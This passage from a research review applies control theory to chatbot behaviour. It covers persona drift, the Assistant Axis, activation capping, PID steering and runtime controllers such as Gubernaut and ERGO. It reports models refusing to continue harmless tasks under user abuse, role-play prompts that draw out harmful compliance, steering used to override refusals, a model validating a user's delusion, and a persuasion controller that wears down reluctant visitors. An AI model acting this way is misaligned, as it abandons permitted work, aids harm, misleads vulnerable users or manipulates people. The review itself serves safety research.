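Several newer models withdraw instead. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks such as coding and planning while a scripted user became more abusive over five messages. Each model had 48 conversations. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to continue in 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Claude Fable 5 never refused to continue and offered further help in all 48, but it stepped back in 42 and did visible work on the task in only 7. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44.

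Across all the models, the rate of outright refusal was zero for the first three messages, about 1% at the fourth and 16% at the fifth. This pattern resembles the step functions in the couples model, where a partner's score has no effect until it passes a threshold. But the script grew harsher with each message, so either the severity of the latest insult or the accumulated abuse could have triggered the refusals. Withdrawal breaks the loop, since a chatbot that has stopped responding can't provoke the user further. However, the users in this study were scripted and couldn't calm down, and Guey and colleagues did not score how hostile the replies were.

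In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, largely from a site where people compare models. Users became slightly more hostile as conversations went on. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of messages flagged for insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. However, a check confirmed only 30% of the flagged insults, so many flags were wrong.

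Users were also more likely to be hostile after the chatbot apologised (3.2% compared with 1.7% otherwise). This doesn't show that apologies provoke people, because a wrong answer can cause both the apology and the anger. When Zeng and colleagues controlled for the user's previous hostility and several other factors, they still found that the odds of hostility were 25% higher after an apology, but they could not control for how badly the chatbot had failed.

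Having its answers rejected repeatedly can also make a model sound distressed. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models impossible puzzles and rejected every answer in a neutral tone. The average frustration in replies from Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns, on a scale from 0 to 10. Models from other developers rarely showed strong frustration. Training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut its share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%.

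Retraining made Gemma much less reactive to rejection, but the model still had only a weak tendency to return to calm once distressed. When the researchers made it continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations remained highly frustrated. An evaluation that always starts with a calm model would miss this weakness.

### Whether the replies do the calming

The most direct evidence on human counsellors comes from comparing a texter's distress just before and just after a volunteer's message. Gong and colleagues found that distress tended to fall after volunteers gave information, suggestions or reassurance, and to rise slightly after questions and restatements. But volunteers choose their replies to suit the moment. They may ask questions while someone is telling a painful story and offer resources once that person is calmer. A milder message also tends to follow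 an unusually distressed one, whatever the volunteer writes. The data are consistent with counsellors damping distress, but they don't show how much of the improvement the counsellors caused.

A field experiment on Reddit comes closer to such a test for chatbots. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people who had posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot, and assigned them to one of five conversational approaches or to a control group without a chatbot. The researchers coded 150 of the 893 participants' conversations by hand. About 21% of these included some hostility, with rates as low as 11% for some approaches. Because the researchers assigned the approach, this is better evidence of a chatbot's influence than a correlation in chat logs. But with only about 30 coded conversations per approach, chance could explain much of the difference.

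In the following month, the participants' toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from the control group's. A calm chatbot may keep an argument from escalating, but in the couples model the user's hostility fades only as fast as the user's inertia allows. To speed up that recovery, the chatbot would have to change how the user reacts, and these studies provide little evidence that chatbots can.

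## Holding a model's persona steady from the inside

Soligo and colleagues made Gemma calmer by retraining it. Researchers can also intervene while a model is running by changing the numbers it computes to produce each word. One of these numbers can serve as a state variable, so nobody has to estimate the model's state by scoring its text.

Each token passes through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. After each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers, called activations. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the list has 8,192 entries. Single entries rarely correspond to anything recognisable, but some weighted combinations of them do. Researchers call such a combination a direction.

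To find a direction for calmness, a researcher can average the activations over many calm replies and over many agitated ones, then subtract the agitated average from the calm one. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (8, 9) for calm replies and (5, 5) for agitated ones. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. To score a new reply with activations (5, 10), the researcher multiplies each number by the matching number in the direction and adds the results: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Calm replies average 12 on this scale and agitated ones 7, so the new reply is close to calm. The researcher can then test whether the direction also affects what the model writes by adding a multiple of it to the activations, which is called steering.

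### An assigned character that fades

Early work on persona stability measured behaviour and looked inside the model only to explain it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each side per round. Each copy had its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful. The researchers went back to each round, replaced the latest message with a test question and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. The test answers never entered the conversation.

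Over 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own instruction less and less during the eight rounds and gradually began to follow the other copy's instead.

Li and colleagues suggest that attention decay is the cause. When a model computes the next token, each attention head spreads weights that sum to 1 over all the earlier tokens. In a head they examined, the share going to the opening instruction stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped at the next turn. If the conversation's length alone diluted the instruction, the share would also have fallen during each reply. They propose that the model's own words stay close to the instruction in activation space, while the other speaker's words introduce new directions that compete with it.

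To test the idea, they raised the instruction's share of attention, π, to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. If k = 0.5, a share of 50% becomes 71% and 10% becomes 32%, so the relative boost grows as attention falls. This is negative feedback on attention, but nothing checks whether the reply is in French. The method reduced drift, with some loss of general knowledge. For a similar loss, repeating the instruction before the user's messages worked better in later rounds.

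This supports attention decay as one cause, though the published example comes from a single attention head in a much smaller Llama model. Sycophancy is another possible cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out that it may pull models away from characters meant to be disagreeable.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies the helpful Assistant, the character that developers train chat models to play by default. The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is a frontier model. They switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

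The researchers first told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. Another model discarded the replies that didn't fit the role. For every remaining role, the researchers averaged the activations over the replies, usually at a middle layer. The roles differed mainly in how similar they were to the Assistant, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for the roles.

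Steering confirmed that this direction affects behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant end and asked it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical prose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an assistant feature found by a different method. Steering against that feature made answers more abstract and whimsical.

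Lu and colleagues then tracked the reading over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects, with three frontier models playing the user. Coding and writing mostly kept the tested models near the Assistant end, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved all three tested models away from that end. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits were associated with high readings, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience were associated with low ones.

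Coding may not keep a model's persona steady over long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long sessions of autonomous programming and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. This shows that technical work doesn't guarantee a stable character, though it doesn't show that the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Replies near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones, but compliance also depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, and the models complied more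 often when playing the demon.

### Momentum or a fresh response

The word "drift" suggests that a model carries its position over from turn to turn. But the model might respond to each message afresh, and the reading might fall only because the user's messages become more emotional. In the one-variable rule, φ would be well above zero if the position carries over and zero if it doesn't.

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers representing their meaning and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends most strongly on the latest user message rather than on the model's previous position. However, they did not include the previous position as a predictor, so they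 did not compare its effect with that of the message.

Their figures are compatible with very different amounts of carry-over, because successive messages in a conversation resemble each other. We calculated this for a simplified case in which a single number summarises each message:

position now = φ·(previous position) + effect of the user's message + noise

| Carry-over (φ) | Correlation between successive messages | Position explained by the latest message | Change explained |
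|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 65% | 9% |

In the last row, the latest message predicts position well partly because it resembles the earlier messages that moved the model there. A model with φ = 0.8 would keep drifting for many turns even if the user's tone stayed the same, while a model with φ = 0 would not drift. Adding the previous position to the regression would help separate these cases. A better test would be to end a drifted transcript and an undrifted one with the same user message and compare the model's position after each.

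Other evidence suggests some carry-over. In one conversation, Qwen's reading dropped at once when a prompt told it to play a broker who deals in inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations raised the reading again, but it took several of them before Qwen began to refuse harmful requests, and then it refused only about half of the time. Part of the delay may come from the role prompt, which was still in the transcript. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied an "immersive" state in which a model becomes theatrical in response to an emotional user. A small Gemma model entered it immediately, while a small Llama model drifted into it over several turns. So the amount of carry-over may differ from model to model.

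Lu and colleagues describe the broker's recovery as evidence of an Assistant attractor, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper, considers whether coherent personas are basins of attraction. But the user's practical questions were pushing Qwen towards the Assistant the whole time, and an attractor would have to draw the model back without them.

### A floor under one number

Lu and colleagues used the axis to intervene as well as to measure. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value, τ, for the reading:

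h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. Suppose τ is 10. If the reading is 12, the minimum of 12 − 10 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the reading is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v, raising the reading to 10. The software does this for every token, at 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

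A thermostat also compares a reading with a target, but its heater warms the room gradually, so it has to measure again to detect the effect. Capping removes the entire shortfall in one step, like a proportional controller with a gain of 1 and no delay, so it can't overshoot. Its effect is closer to that of a doorstop, which lets a door move freely up to a limit and doesn't pull it back towards the closed position. Still, capping has a stored target, a measurement and a correction, so τ qualifies as a set point, although it works in only one direction.

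Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes capping as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range. But the floor that worked best was roughly the average value for ordinary Assistant replies. Unless the distribution is very skewed, a large share of normal activations fall below that floor, and capping raises those too.

The main test used 1,100 prompts in which a role encourages the model to answer a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's summary. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% reduction would leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. Performance held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings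 on the same kinds of test, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefits of capping.

These prompts test a single reply, so they don't show whether capping prevents drift over a conversation. To test this, Lu and colleagues replayed whole conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening a mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen was cautious at first but ended by telling the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". When the same user messages were replayed with capping, Qwen stayed measured and did not encourage the belief.

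The replay shows that capping changed Qwen's replies to the same user messages. It doesn't show how the user would have reacted, because their later messages were replies to the uncapped model. A person who got sober answers from the start might have calmed down, argued or left. The replay also combines two effects, because capping alters the current reply and keeps earlier drifted replies out of the transcript. Switching the cap off after ten turns would separate them. If Qwen stayed measured, the cleaner transcript would account for much of capping's effect.

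### PID control across layers

Capping corrects a shortfall without keeping a record of earlier ones. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a method that does keep such a record. It builds on ordinary steering, which adds to each layer a multiple of the difference between average activations for wanted and unwanted examples. That difference is the remaining error, so ordinary steering amounts to proportional control and has the same usual weakness, which is that it leaves part of the error uncorrected.

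Nguyen and colleagues add the integral and derivative terms of the PID rule from the first section, applying them across layers instead of turns. The integral term sums the gaps at earlier layers and removes the leftover error, or at least the part that steering can correct. In their tests, the integral term pushed the gap past zero before it settled, and the derivative term reduced this overshoot.

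In practice, PID steering reduced toxicity only slightly more than ordinary steering. Without steering, a judge model rated 13.4% of Gemma 2 2B's continuations as toxic. The best version of ordinary steering cut this to 3.2%, and PID steering to 2.9%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 15.0%, 5.1% and 4.4%. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation across ten runs. Both methods lowered each model's score on a general-knowledge test by roughly one or two points.

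The same controller can also serve the opposite aim, since a stable controller can have a harmful target. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to override refusals, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 92.7% of harmful requests, compared with 90.4% under ordinary steering. They describe such figures as reductions, but in this test a higher score means more harmful compliance.

The layer number serves as time in this controller. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the gains and the layers, the gap stays bounded as activations pass through the network. That process ends at the last layer and starts again for the next token, so the controller carries no sum of errors from one turn to the next. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a conversation. If steering removes 90% of a user's influence within every reply, but the influence grows by 20% per turn, the remaining tenth also grows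 by 20% per turn and after 13 turns is as large as the original influence was.

The controller also does not respond to the conversation in progress, because Nguyen and colleagues calculate the gaps from example prompts in advance and then apply the finished vectors to new prompts. Capping is closer to feedback control because it reads the activations of the current reply. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller for robot models that measures its error at successive moments. A version for dialogue would have to sum the errors over turns in the same way.

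### What one number leaves free

A model can stay at the same point on the Assistant Axis while changing in every other direction. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variation among roles. All the role dimensions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, though much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar. The 26% to 35% of harmful prompts that might still succeed under capping would be cases where the model gives an unacceptable reply despite an acceptable position on the axis.

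Danilov and colleagues give a more specific reason for concern. They broke activations down into much finer features and found that models playing a role keep many of the Assistant's features and add others for immersion and for the particular character. Protecting only the Assistant features might therefore leave the added ones untouched. The Assistant Axis is a broader measure that probably captures some of both. Danilov and colleagues regard immersion as a counterpart of drift along this axis.

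Studies of other steering methods support the same conclusion. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that compressing a character's backstory into one vector preserved broad traits, such as political orientation, but lost subtler ones. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared many behaviours and concluded that steering has a powerful effect on mood but does not reliably enforce constraints on facts or identity.

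The Assistant character may also have faults. Ko and Geiping cite the blogger nostalgebraist's argument that training never defines this character coherently and leaves the model to fill in the gaps. If a developer has trained the Assistant to flatter people, holding the model close to that character could preserve the flattery.

However, capping did change what the models wrote, and judges rated the text without seeing the reading. Harmful replies fell by half or more, which would not have happened if the bad behaviour had just moved to another direction. The objection is stronger for long conversations, where pressure from a user has more time to move the model in other directions, and for problems such as flattery that the harm tests didn't cover. Tracking flattery and several other directions through the replayed conversations would test this directly. If they move further with the cap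 on than off, the cap is displacing the drift instead of stopping it.

Capping also requires access to a model's activations, which most companies that build on someone else's model don't have. They can only change the text they give the model. In *ContextEcho*, a single anchoring message moved all 23 models back towards the usual Assistant tone, but condensing the transcript did not reliably do this.

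## Steering a dialogue from outside with reminders, risk scores and PID rules

A company that can't access a model's activations can still measure the conversation at each turn and change the text the model receives next. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that training can't anticipate every user and situation, so reliable behaviour also requires a mechanism that senses and corrects problems while the model is running. The systems below mostly use text as the actuator.

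### What a prompt can reach

Text is a useful actuator only if it can change the model's output enough. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested this for a single token in *What's the Magic Word?* They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and had a program search for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model produce it. With three open models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely. Even some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

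In control theory, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some input can produce. Bhargava and colleagues call a model k-ε controllable if prompts of up to k tokens can reach at least a share 1 − ε of the targets. The 97% result corresponds to k = 10 and ε = 0.03. However, the program searched for each prompt with the target and the passage already fixed, and the prompts didn't have to make sense. A controller in a dialogue has to choose readable text before it observes the user's reaction.

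*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole conversations. It tests which values of a measured quantity, such as formality, a user can produce within a given number of turns, and whether this is possible from every starting prompt. The method samples many conversations and records the values that occur. If formality is divided into ten bands, we calculate from the paper's formula that 104 conversations are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every band that sampled conversations reach at least 5% of the time. Language and image models were seldom controllable in this sense, even on simple tasks. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a carefully optimised prompt may still reach a band that random sampling misses.

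### Giving the chatbot a delusion score

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, used a risk score in this way. They selected 1,166 Reddit users with at least 100 posts in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and a comparison group from forums on subjects such as cooking and physics. GPT-5-nano imitated each person's writing style from five of their posts. This simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with a small Llama or Qwen model.

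The state variable, DelusionScore, is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a user message is to be delusion-related. The classifier first converts each message into 384 numbers. With GPT-5, the at-risk group's score averaged 0.75 and rose by 0.021 per turn, while the comparison group's fell by 0.013. A turn here probably means one of the user's 17 messages, since a steady rise of 0.021 per message over 34 messages, with an average of 0.75, would take the score above 1.

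In the intervention, the software scored the user's latest message and inserted the result into the chatbot's instructions, with a request to respond "accordingly". The at-risk group's score then fell by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5, and by similar amounts with the other two models.

The rise without the intervention is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When the two groups were not matched, the at-risk slope was −0.001 with GPT-5 but still positive with Llama and Qwen. Matching should not have affected this slope, because the matched sample included all 1,166 at-risk users. The unmatched conversations had a higher average score, 0.81, so they had less room to rise, but the paper doesn't explain why the same group scored differently.

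The classifier is also a crude sensor. Shimgekar and colleagues trained it on posts labelled by the forum they came from, so it partly detects subject matter. In their example conversations, a comparison user's opening remark that someone "got himself a fat paycheck" scores 0.45, higher than the 0.42 for an at-risk user who imagines a different life that feels more real than this one. When people rated 100 messages, the classifier's bands agreed with 76% of their ratings.

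This weakness is more serious because the same score is both sensor and outcome. A chatbot could lower the score by changing the subject, even if the user's belief stayed the same. As a partial check, two annotators judged whether delusion-related language decreased in 100 conversations, and their labels matched the experimental condition 88% of the time. The language probably did change, but Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show a change in belief.

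The simulated users widen that gap. Their word use was closer to that of their own Reddit authors than to that of random users from the same group, but this test didn't measure how those authors respond to doubt. In one example, a simulated user describes a café that she seems to remember rather than imagine. After a few sceptical replies, she answers, "Maybe. I guess I've been thinking about it a lot lately," whereas a person with a firm conviction might argue or leave.

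It is also unclear whether the score's value matters. The prompt gives no target and no rule for responding to a high score, so the chatbot's model determines the size of the correction. The prompt mentions delusion in every turn, which may be enough to make the model cautious. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give some chatbots the live score, others a score recorded from a different conversation, and others a fixed warning. If all three worked equally well, measuring the live conversation would add no benefit over a fixed warning.

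A small pilot at the 2026 ICML conference gives some reason to expect this. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding messages with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. Nine simulated people each had a 12-turn conversation under each condition, and language models rated how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the rating by 0.55 relative to no intervention, but by only 0.03 relative to the single instruction. The 95% interval for the second difference includes a benefit from repetition of up to 0.20. Repetition may matter more in longer conversations, since models gradually stopped following old instructions in the 50-turn tests described earlier.

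### A PID rule for a reluctant customer

*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) applies PID control to a simulated sales conversation. One language model plays a visitor to a financial company's website, and another plays the company's chatbot, which tries to get the visitor to contact an adviser. The state variable is the visitor's resistance to contacting an adviser, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (complete refusal). The visitor's model outputs this value at each turn.

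In their worked example, the target is 0.15 and resistance is falling very slowly:

| Turn | Resistance | Error (target minus resistance) | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.37 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.35 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0.49 | −0.34 | −1.46 |

The gains are 1 for the present error, 0.2 for the sum and 0.5 for the latest change, which is +0.01. The controller's output is therefore:

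1 × (−0.34) + 0.2 × (−1.46) + 0.5 × 0.01 = −0.627

The integral term contributes −0.292, nearly as much as the present error does. If resistance stayed at 0.49 for another turn, the integral term would contribute more. Liss and colleagues intend this growing sum to force a change when a conversation stalls.

In the published rule, however, the output limits the resistance score that the visitor's model may report next, on a second scale from 1 to 5. It therefore alters the measurement, not what the chatbot writes. Under a separate rule, the software switches to another persuasion strategy or ends the conversation if resistance stays the same for at least three turns.

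The limits also don't have the effect described in the example. The software doubles the output's absolute value and keeps the result between 1 and 2, which gives 1.254 here. If the score has been falling, the next one may fall by up to this amount but not rise. If it has been flat or rising, the next one may rise by up to this amount but not fall. In the stalled example, the visitor can therefore report the same resistance or more, but not less. As printed, the rule reinforces existing trends, which is positive feedback. It also ignores the sign of the output, so it would respond in the same way if resistance were too low.

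Over 60,425 simulated visits, the full system got 78.1% of visitors to choose contact with an adviser and end with resistance below 0.40, compared with 46.1% for an ordinary chatbot. We can't attribute this gain to PID control, because the full system also included a program that learned which of four persuasion strategies suited each visitor and another that tracked the visitor's likely intentions. Success also depends on the score that the controller restricts. The most willing visitors started with an average resistance of 0.20, so many of them could meet the 0.40 threshold without being persuaded.

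Liss and colleagues warn that their results come only from simulations and that a human visitor wouldn't report a resistance score. A real system would have to infer resistance from the visitor's messages, and it couldn't restrict what the visitor felt.

### Who chooses the set point

A controller's equations work equally well for any target. Here the company sets a target of 0.15 for a quantity in the visitor's mind and uses the same target for every visitor. When a visitor in one example says, "I'd rather research this myself first", her refusal counts as an error. The error accumulates as she keeps refusing, and another part of the rule raises the proportional gain after the third turn.

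The system had its largest effects on two types of visitor who otherwise almost never contacted an adviser. The contact rate rose from 0.6% to 69.3% among self-directed younger visitors and from 1.0% to 63.8% among visitors sceptical of fees. Among bereaved visitors, it fell from 90.1% to 65.6%, which Liss and colleagues attribute to the system imposing a persuasion strategy where empathy would have been enough. They distinguish between what is best from the visitor's perspective and what the company wants, but evaluate the system mainly on the latter.

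A chatbot can lower someone's resistance without manipulating them. A visitor might change her mind because she learns that an adviser can answer a question the website can't, or she might agree because the chatbot has worn her down. Both would appear as the same fall in resistance, so a controller that measures only resistance can't favour good reasons over pressure. Regulation becomes manipulation when the controller uses whatever works to move a person towards a target that she doesn't know about and would reject if she did.

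A better state variable would be whether the chatbot has answered the visitor's question, since she presumably shares that goal. The system could also end the attempt if she clearly refuses. Developers can check whether the strategy would still work if the chatbot disclosed its target at the start.

The problem is harder when the target is meant to protect the user. A novelist describing an imaginary café might get a high DelusionScore and resent a chatbot that keeps questioning whether the café is real. But the user's agreement can't be the only standard, because someone with a dangerous delusion may reject the target that would protect her. A developer therefore needs a more accurate sensor when relying more heavily on a target that users haven't accepted.

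### Regulating the agent's own temper

Gubernaut avoids part of this problem because it regulates the chatbot instead of the user. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes it as fixed code that keeps an agent calm under provocation. Sharma is the founder of Gubernaut Research, which develops the system. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates each user message for intensity, I, from 0 to 1, and valence, v, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The code then calculates a level of provocation:

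P = I · max(0, −v)

A message with an intensity of 0.8 and a valence of −0.5 gives P = 0.4. An equally intense but friendly message gives zero. Provocation feeds a running total called arousal:

arousal ← clip(arousal + g·P − d)

g is the gain, d is a constant decay, and "clip" keeps the result within fixed limits. Sharma doesn't publish the constants. If g were 0.5 and d were 0.1, each message with P = 0.4 would add 0.1, so four of them would raise arousal from 0 to 0.4. Four friendly messages would bring it back to zero. Messages with P of 0.2 or less would never raise arousal, however many the user sent.

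The decay does not depend on how high arousal is, so it is not a restoring force in the sense used here. Arousal still returns to its baseline when the provocation stops.

The code chooses between several "postures", which are fixed instructions combined with a limit on temperature. High arousal or a single very hostile message triggers an instruction to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. Repetition in the user's messages triggers a request for a new angle. After an attack ends, the code instructs the model to engage afresh without defensiveness.

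The controller receives only numbers, so an attacker can't insert instructions into it. But the rating model and the model that writes the replies both read the user's text, so an attacker could try to mislead either of them.

Gubernaut measures the user's hostility but not how calm the chatbot's replies are. Engineers call this feedforward control because the controller responds to the disturbance without checking the result. If the chatbot ignored its posture and became hostile, the controller would detect this only indirectly, for example if the user then became more hostile. In Sharma's tests, the user's messages followed a fixed script, so even this indirect feedback was absent.

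The tests used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 17 single messages, most of them provocations, and five scripted 10-turn sequences, with and without Gubernaut. All four models then rated the replies for reactivity on a scale from 1 to 5. On the single messages, replies with Gubernaut were rated less reactive in 15 of the 16 combinations of writer and judge, significantly in 13. The average reduction was 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61 for Claude, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm without Gubernaut.

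These 16 results come from only four independent sets of replies, each rated by four judges. More importantly, arousal can't build up over a single message, so the main result doesn't test the accumulator. Gubernaut also did better on the longer sequences, which do test it, by 0.22 points for GPT-5.5, 0.42 for Claude and 1.06 for Gemini. But the version with Gubernaut also had different background instructions, a memory and usually a lower temperature.

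During development, a fault in the test software kept valence from reaching the controller, so P was always zero and the calming posture never switched on. The results with the development models still passed. Sharma discloses the fault and attributes the improvement to the surrounding architecture, including its calm default posture.

Sharma's main argument for a real control loop is that arousal rose under attack and fell after the user apologised, in the same way with all four models. But the equation produces this pattern whenever the ratings go from hostile to friendly, whatever the chatbot writes. Only the ratings of the chatbot's replies can provide evidence about the chatbot. Those ratings stayed low after the apologies, but a fixed instruction to stay calm might have had the same effect. Sharma hasn't yet run that comparison and describes it as the priority for further work.

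The first version of Gubernaut used intensity without valence, so it treated an emotional apology as further pressure and arousal rose. Adding valence fixed this, but a manipulative message in a warm tone does not register as provocation. In a sequence that moved from flattery to contempt, all four models talked about themselves more over the conversation, with or without Gubernaut. The increase was smaller with Gubernaut for three of them but larger for Claude.

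### Resets when the model becomes uncertain

A controller can also use the model's own uncertainty as its sensor. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, applied this to the tasks from Laban and colleagues, in which a user reveals an instruction piece by piece. For each token in a reply, the software calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities:

H = −sum over all tokens of p·ln(p)

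Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.33. The software averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply. If the average has risen by more than a threshold since the previous reply, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues without the old replies.

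The trigger resembles a derivative term alone, since it responds to a sudden rise in uncertainty and ignores the level. The threshold for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.03, so uncertainty could rise by 0.02 every turn without causing a reset.

Across five kinds of task, GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it achieved when given the whole instruction at once. The resets may not explain all of this improvement. GPT-4o had one reset for every 51 pieces of instruction, and a question had about six pieces, which implies roughly 12 resets per 100 questions. Even if each reset had turned a complete failure into a perfect answer, the score would have risen by only about 12 points, half the reported gain. The published reset rate is an average across tasks, so resets may have been very frequent in a few of them. The baseline scores may also explain part of the gain, because Khalid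 and colleagues took them from the earlier study instead of running those conversations again.

Their comparison of different ways to time resets is more informative. On a task that involved calling software functions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.5 points from resets triggered by entropy, 8.5 from resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 from random ones, even though the entropy method used the fewest resets. On database questions, the model gained 40 points with the entropy method and 26 with fixed intervals, but the entropy method used more than twice as many resets. The first result suggests timing matters, though each task had only 50 questions.

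### Limits on copying a user's style

A chatbot that copies its user's style can seem friendly, but its character may change whenever the user's tone does. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, describes each message with eight numbers, including informality, sentiment and sentence length. One rule for updating the chatbot's style, b, in response to the user's style, u, is:

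b(t) = b(t−1) + α·(u(t) − b(t−1))

This is the proportional controller from the first section, with the user's current style as a moving target and α as the gain. Brandt also limits each step to 0.25. Suppose the chatbot's informality is 0, the user's jumps to 2, and α is 0.5. The chatbot would move to 1 in one turn without the limit, but with it the chatbot moves only to 0.25 and takes six turns to reach 1.5.

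In a simulation based on 162 people's chats, replacing full copying of the user's style with smoothing and the limit raised the similarity between the chatbot's successive styles from 0.54 to 0.88. Sudden changes between formal, neutral and informal language fell from 25% of turns to 9%. The chatbot's similarity to the user's style also fell, from 1 to 0.83.

These figures assume that the chatbot achieves exactly the style it aims for. When real models wrote the replies, the similarity between successive styles rose by only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.34 in the simulation. The models didn't follow the style instructions precisely, which limits how precisely a controller can steer the style.

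The limit slows drift without stopping it. On a scale where 1 means an identical style, the chatbot's similarity to its original character was 0.08 with full copying and only 0.11 with the limit. If the user keeps writing in one style, the chatbot eventually adopts it. Brandt also tested a version that addresses this problem directly by pulling the chatbot back when it moves too far from its original character.

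### Sensors, actuators, delays and costs

The systems differ in what they measure, what they change and how soon a correction takes effect:

| System | Measures | Changes | Takes effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DelusionScore | User's latest message | A number in the instructions | In the next reply | Classifier errors |
| PID rule | Visitor's reported resistance | Range of the next reported score | At the visitor's next turn | Needs a score that people don't provide |
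| Gubernaut | Hostility and repetition in user's messages | Instructions and temperature | In the next reply | An extra model call per turn |
| Periodic grounding | Nothing | Reminder text | At the next scheduled reminder | Extra tokens |
| ERGO | Rise in the model's uncertainty | The whole history | Before the conversation continues | Two extra model calls per reset |
| Style limit | User's style and chatbot's last style | Style instructions | Gradually, over several turns | Text analysis at every turn |

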